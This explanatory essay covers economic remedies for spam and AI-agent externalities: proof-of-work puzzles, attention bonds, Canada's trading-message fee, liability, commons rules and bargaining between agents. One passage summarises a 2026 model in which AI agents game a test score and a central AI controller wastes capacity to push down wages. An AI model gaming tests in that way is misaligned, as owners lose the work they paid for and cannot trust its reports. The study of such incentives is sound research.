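Charging real money for email has never been popular. Laurie and Clayton (*“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not To Work*, 2004) calculated that one cent per email would cost $91 billion a year. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed that senders instead use computing time to solve a puzzle for each message. This would hardly burden someone who writes ten emails a day but would slow down anyone who sends millions.

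Adam Back's Hashcash is the best-known version of this idea, called proof of work. The sender's computer runs the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of binary digits. The computer keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average number of tries, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient's computer can check the result by running the function once, and a spammer can't reuse the number for anyone else because the address is part of the input.

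In their paper of the same name, Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a computer, with power and an internet connection, would cost a spammer no more than $1 a day. At the highest prices spammers had charged, about a tenth of a cent per message, 2,000 messages a day would cover this cost and a modest wage. A puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to limit each computer to that number. But spammers could also hijack a million computers. Keeping spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail would then mean limiting each computer to 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes almost six minutes.

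A limit of 250 emails a day could restrict some customers, even though the average computer sent about 60, not counting mailing lists. When Laurie and Clayton examined about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56 percent sent more than four times the average. Many people also turned on their computers shortly before writing, which left little time to solve puzzles in advance. A six-minute puzzle allows only about ten emails an hour, and 13 percent of customers sometimes sent more than that.

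Back proposed in reply that people solve puzzles only when writing to someone for the first time. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the numbers but said it would introduce many complications. In 2006 Debin Liu and L. Jean Camp argued that proof of work could work if the difficulty varied between senders. Levine (2006), in *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage*, objected that it would still fail while spammers controlled so many hijacked machines.

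Another disadvantage of puzzles is that, unlike fees, they use up real resources. If each sender in the table spent $10 on computing instead of paying a $10 fee, the 500 remaining messages would use $5,000 of computing and turn the $2,500 net benefit into a $2,500 loss, which is worse than free email. Puzzles make more sense where most messages are worth almost nothing to their senders, or where legitimate senders have idle computers.

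Such puzzles would also do little to deter AI agents looking for work. On a computer that costs $1 a day, a six-minute puzzle costs 0.4 cents. The agent in the earlier example netted one cent per customized email, so it would still make about 0.6 cents on each one, while using about 10 cents' worth of the reader's time.

### Deposits that the reader can keep

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes letting each reader set the price of a message from a stranger, because readers know better than any tax office what their time is worth. The stranger must put up a deposit, called an attention bond, before the message goes through. After reading it, the recipient either returns the money or keeps it. People the recipient already knows can write for free.

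The expected charge is the deposit times the chance of losing it. With a deposit of 10 cents, a letter that annoys one reader in 20 costs its sender half a cent on average, and an advertisement that annoys 19 in 20 costs 9.5 cents. Senders know what they are sending, so the deposit gives them a reason to choose their recipients carefully.

Bonds can do better than even a perfect filter. Suppose reading a message takes 2 cents' worth of the recipient's time, and the message's value to the recipient is evenly distributed between zero and 2 cents. A perfect filter would delete every such message. But if the messages' value to their senders is evenly distributed between zero and 20 cents, most of them are worth sending. The recipient loses one cent on average, so the corrective charge is one cent, and 95 percent of the messages would still be sent.

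A recipient who keeps every deposit would ask for much more. In this model, the price that earns the recipient the most is

best price for the recipient = ½ × (the most any sender would pay + the recipient's average loss)

That is half of 21 cents, or 10.5 cents. At this price fewer than half of the messages go out, and sender and recipient together lose a quarter of the benefit they could have had. A government fee would avoid this overcharging, but it would have to be the same amount for everybody, and it would apply to friends as well as strangers.

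Deposits also give people a reason to attract unwanted mail. Someone could invent a thousand experts, publish their addresses and keep the deposits of every AI agent that wrote to them.

It matters who gets the money from a charge on email, because a provider that keeps the fee has a reason to sell more of its users' attention. In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne discussed plans by Yahoo and AOL to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. He expected this to reduce fraud but increase advertising, since companies that could afford the fee would get their mail through.

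### Canada's fee on trading messages

Until April 2012, Canada's stock market regulator recovered its costs by charging for trades. It then added a fee for every message on the exchanges, whether an order, a change or a cancellation. The fee was about 0.022 cents per message in the first month.

Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared March and April for the shares of 248 companies and found that the number of messages fell by around 30 percent. Over the two months, 94 of the 3,516 trader identifiers sent about 82 percent of the messages. Those 94 had sent an average of 250,000 messages a day each in February, so the average one would have owed only about $55 a day. Malinova and colleagues attribute the strong response to uncertainty about the price. The regulator divided its costs according to each trader's share of all messages,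 so nobody knew the price in advance, and the few firms that sent most of the messages could have faced a large bill if others cut back.

The fee also made trading more expensive. The average spread rose by 9 percent, because market makers who update their offers less often lose more to faster traders and widen the spread to compensate. In this version of the study, small investors didn't pay measurably more to trade immediately, but they lost more on their own standing offers. A 2018 version found that they did pay 0.9 basis points more, or 90 cents on a $10,000 trade.

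*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) studied about 1.2 million trades by institutions such as funds. After the fee began, trades above roughly $2 million became cheaper and smaller ones more expensive, because the basic cost of a trade rose by about three basis points but large trades moved prices about 15 percent less. The likely reason for the smaller price movements is that fast traders detect a large order in progress and trade in the same direction, and the fee made it more expensive for them to keep adjusting their offers.

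These are before-and-after comparisons in one country, and the first covers only two months, but they are still a useful warning about charging for the wrong thing. The regulator set the fee to recover the cost of monitoring the market, not to match the harm from a message, and many of the messages were cancellations that helped keep spreads narrow. A batch auction is better targeted because it removes the reward for being a few millionths of a second faster. Base's minimum gas price is also well targeted because a failed search harms others mainly by using computing capacity, which the price covers.

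### Limits, identification and liability

Canada's regulator could collect its fee because every order came through a licensed broker and carried a trader's identifier. Most of the internet has no such system, and a person can give one AI agent as many names as they like. This affects four other remedies differently.

| Remedy | Who enforces it | What extra identities do | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
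| Rate limits | A platform, email provider or agency | Multiply the allowance | People with an honest reason to send a lot |
| Agent identification | Whoever issues and checks the credentials | Little, if all of them lead to one owner | People who need to stay anonymous or can't get a credential |
| Liability for whoever deploys the agent | Courts, or providers through their contracts | Hide who should pay | Small operators who can't risk a penalty |
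| Shared rules | The users and the monitors they appoint | Enlarge one member's share | Outsiders and newcomers |

A rate limit works much like a fee whose size depends on the price of a new identity:

cost of avoiding the limit, per message = cost of a new identity / messages allowed per identity

If a new account costs $1 and can send 100 messages before it reaches the limit, extra messages cost one cent each. At a tenth of a cent per account, they cost a thousandth of a cent, and the limit hardly matters. Making new accounts expensive would fix this, but honest newcomers would have to pay too. Loder and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick (2001), who found that newcomers to an open community have to "pay their dues" for this reason.

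Limits are harder to avoid when each agent has a credential naming the person or company responsible for it. If the credential named only the agent, someone running a thousand copies could claim a thousand allowances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure on which other controls depend. It also explains why the problem gets harder when agents operate outside their own organization. An organization can control all of its own agents, and several organizations on one platform can agree on rules, but no central authority governs agents that meet on the open internet.

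One problem with liability is that no reader will sue over one cent. In the mid-2000s, Greenberg and Cheriton, in *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification*, proposed solving this through the companies that carry email. Bulk senders would have to label advertisements by subject so that people could filter them. If a recipient complained about a mislabeled advertisement, their provider would charge 10 cents to the company that had passed it on. That company would charge the one before it, and so on until the charge reached the sender's own provider. Each provider would keep a record of recent messages so that nobody could complain about one that never existed.

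The sender's provider would then have a reason to control its customers. It might allow 100 emails a week and close an account after ten complaints in three months. Greenberg and Cheriton calculate that a customer could cost the provider at most $20.90, less than a monthly fee of $30. With the penalty, the AI agent that earns two cents per message and spends one would also lose money if more than one recipient in ten complained.

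An advantage of this arrangement is that someone with money is always liable for the sender. One of Schneier's correspondents claimed to be an agent with $4.75 in its wallet, which would cover only 47 complaints. But a provider that is liable for its customers may refuse those it considers risky, and people whose computers are hijacked would have to pay for mail they never meant to send.

Shared rules can work without a government or company in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation channels together for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Successful communities usually also had clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that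 started small.

The Törbel rule was hard to cheat because it depended on hay, which was scarce, and registering cows under a second name would not have produced any more of it. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly base each owner's allowance on completed sales or a cash deposit. Ostrom's conditions are much harder to meet for email or search results, where the people who cause the harm and those who suffer it are mostly strangers and nobody can count the members.

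### Taxing AI and relying on prices

Governments could also tax AI itself without having to identify each agent. Faivre and Cen describe several American measures. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, and Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Ohio requires large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

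Faivre and Cen write that such taxes could discourage harm, share AI's gains and costs more fairly, and pay for oversight. They add that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other rules need more votes in the Senate. But it is hard to decide which computing counts as AI, companies can move to places with lower taxes, and customers may end up paying. They also consider taxation a poor remedy for violations of rights, such as loss of privacy.

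Taxes on electricity or computing suit harms that grow with use, such as strain on the power grid. They work poorly for unwanted messages. If an email costs one cent to write and 10 cents to read, the tax on its computing would have to be about 1,000 percent to cover the reader's cost. The same rate would apply to a hospital's AI system that sends no unwanted messages. Revenue from such taxes could still pay for regulators who deal with the messages in other ways.

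In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether ordinary prices might already restrain AI agents. In the model, a company gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent values the company's profit, but it also values a score the owner doesn't care about, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the intended work. It divides its capacity between profit and the score so that the last unit used for each is worth the same to it.

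If agents everywhere waste capacity on their scores, workers have less useful AI to work with, so companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes useful AI work more profitable, which draws the agents back toward it. But wasted capacity also raises the risk of a loss that hits every company. If there is a 10 percent chance of losing half of all output, a dollar of profit is worth 95 cents on average, while the agent's score keeps its full value. The agents then waste more, which raises the risk further. The economy can settle in either a good state with little waste or a bad one with a lot.

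Each investor ignores the small effect of their own AI capacity on this risk. In the simplest version of the model, a small coordinated cut in capacity can therefore make people better off. But in an example with two industries, charging for capacity in one industry helps, while charging for it in the other does harm. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with little waste. This is weak evidence because the numbers are AI models' guesses.

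The price effect also depends on the waste costing the owner money. When an agent sends spam because its owner wants it to, the spam doesn't reduce the owner's profit, so the price effect doesn't protect the recipients.

### Would well-behaved agents be enough?

Developers could instead build agents that hold back when the harm to others would exceed the gain. How much this helps depends on what limits the number of actions. If only a thousand people would ever send the messages, and half of them use these agents, the harm falls by half.

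Under free entry, by contrast, many people can abstain without reducing the number of attempts. Suppose 10,000 people could enter the $100 draw, where entry stops at about 100 attempts. If 9,000 decide never to enter, the other 1,000 can still fill all 100 places. The number of attempts doesn't begin to fall until more than 99 percent of people abstain. Blockchain bots are probably closer to this case, since hundreds of new ones appeared within weeks when two new tokens created an opportunity.

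Building restraint into the underlying models would reach many agents at once, but it would work only if nearly every supplier took part. If four companies each supply a quarter of the possible entrants and three of them build in restraint, the fourth company's 2,500 customers can still make all 100 attempts. Some customers of the other three would also switch to the fourth, which gives each company a reason to wait for its rivals to act first. A law could bind all four companies, but it would be hard to enforce against people who download a model and remove the restraint.

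Even a considerate agent may lack the information it needs to avoid harm. An agent that sends one polite email to Jeff Sebo can't see the other 39 in his inbox. The platform can count them, so a platform-level check, like the one iLands considered, could prevent harm that no single agent would notice. But tighter central control isn't always safer. Pinter also considers a single AI controller that directs agents at many companies. It would give more weight to the risk they share, but it could also gain by wasting capacity to push down wages, so total waste could rise or fall.

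### Bargaining between agents

The economist Ronald Coase suggested bargaining as another possibility in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If people can bargain at no cost and it is clear who has which rights, they will agree on the outcome with the greatest total benefit, whoever has the rights to begin with. Suppose a message to one reader is worth a tenth of a cent to the sender and costs the reader a cent. The message won't go out, whoever has the right to decide. If the reader has the right to refuse it, the sender won't offer enough to change the reader's mind, and if the sender has the right to send it, the reader can pay a fifth of a cent to stop it.

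AI agents might be able to bargain over a one-cent charge, which isn't worth a person's time because the most they could save is nine-tenths of a cent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two assistants trying to book the same hotel room for their users. One gives up the room in return for a payment and later spends the money on something its user wants more. Jurcys and Fenwick hope that similar bargaining could let individual authors license their work to AI companies, within a system of legal rules, technical standards and outside supervision.

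Easy bargaining works best when the parties can identify each other and each controls what the other wants, as with the hotel room. Email is harder because negotiation requires communication and unwanted communication is the problem, as Loder and colleagues note. Agents could negotiate without troubling their users, but if readers pay a fifth of a cent to anyone who might otherwise write, the payments will keep attracting new agents that exist only to collect them. Readers must therefore hold the right to refuse email when entry is free.

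Harms that fall on many people at once are harder still to bargain over. Suppose noise from a data center bothers 1,000 neighbors, the harm to each is worth $1, and insulation would cost $600. If the company has the right to make the noise, the neighbors should pay for the insulation. But each is better off telling their agent to say they don't mind the noise and letting the others pay. Software makes it easy to ask all 1,000 but doesn't give them a reason to answer truthfully.

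Bargaining can also favor people with better software. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants win better deals for their users. They expect this to matter more when assistants negotiate constantly, and compare the result to high-speed trading. Careful rules could reduce these problems, but companies are already connecting their agents to the ordinary economy, and no single company or government controls how closely the two become linked. Many parties would therefore have to agree on the rules for bargaining.
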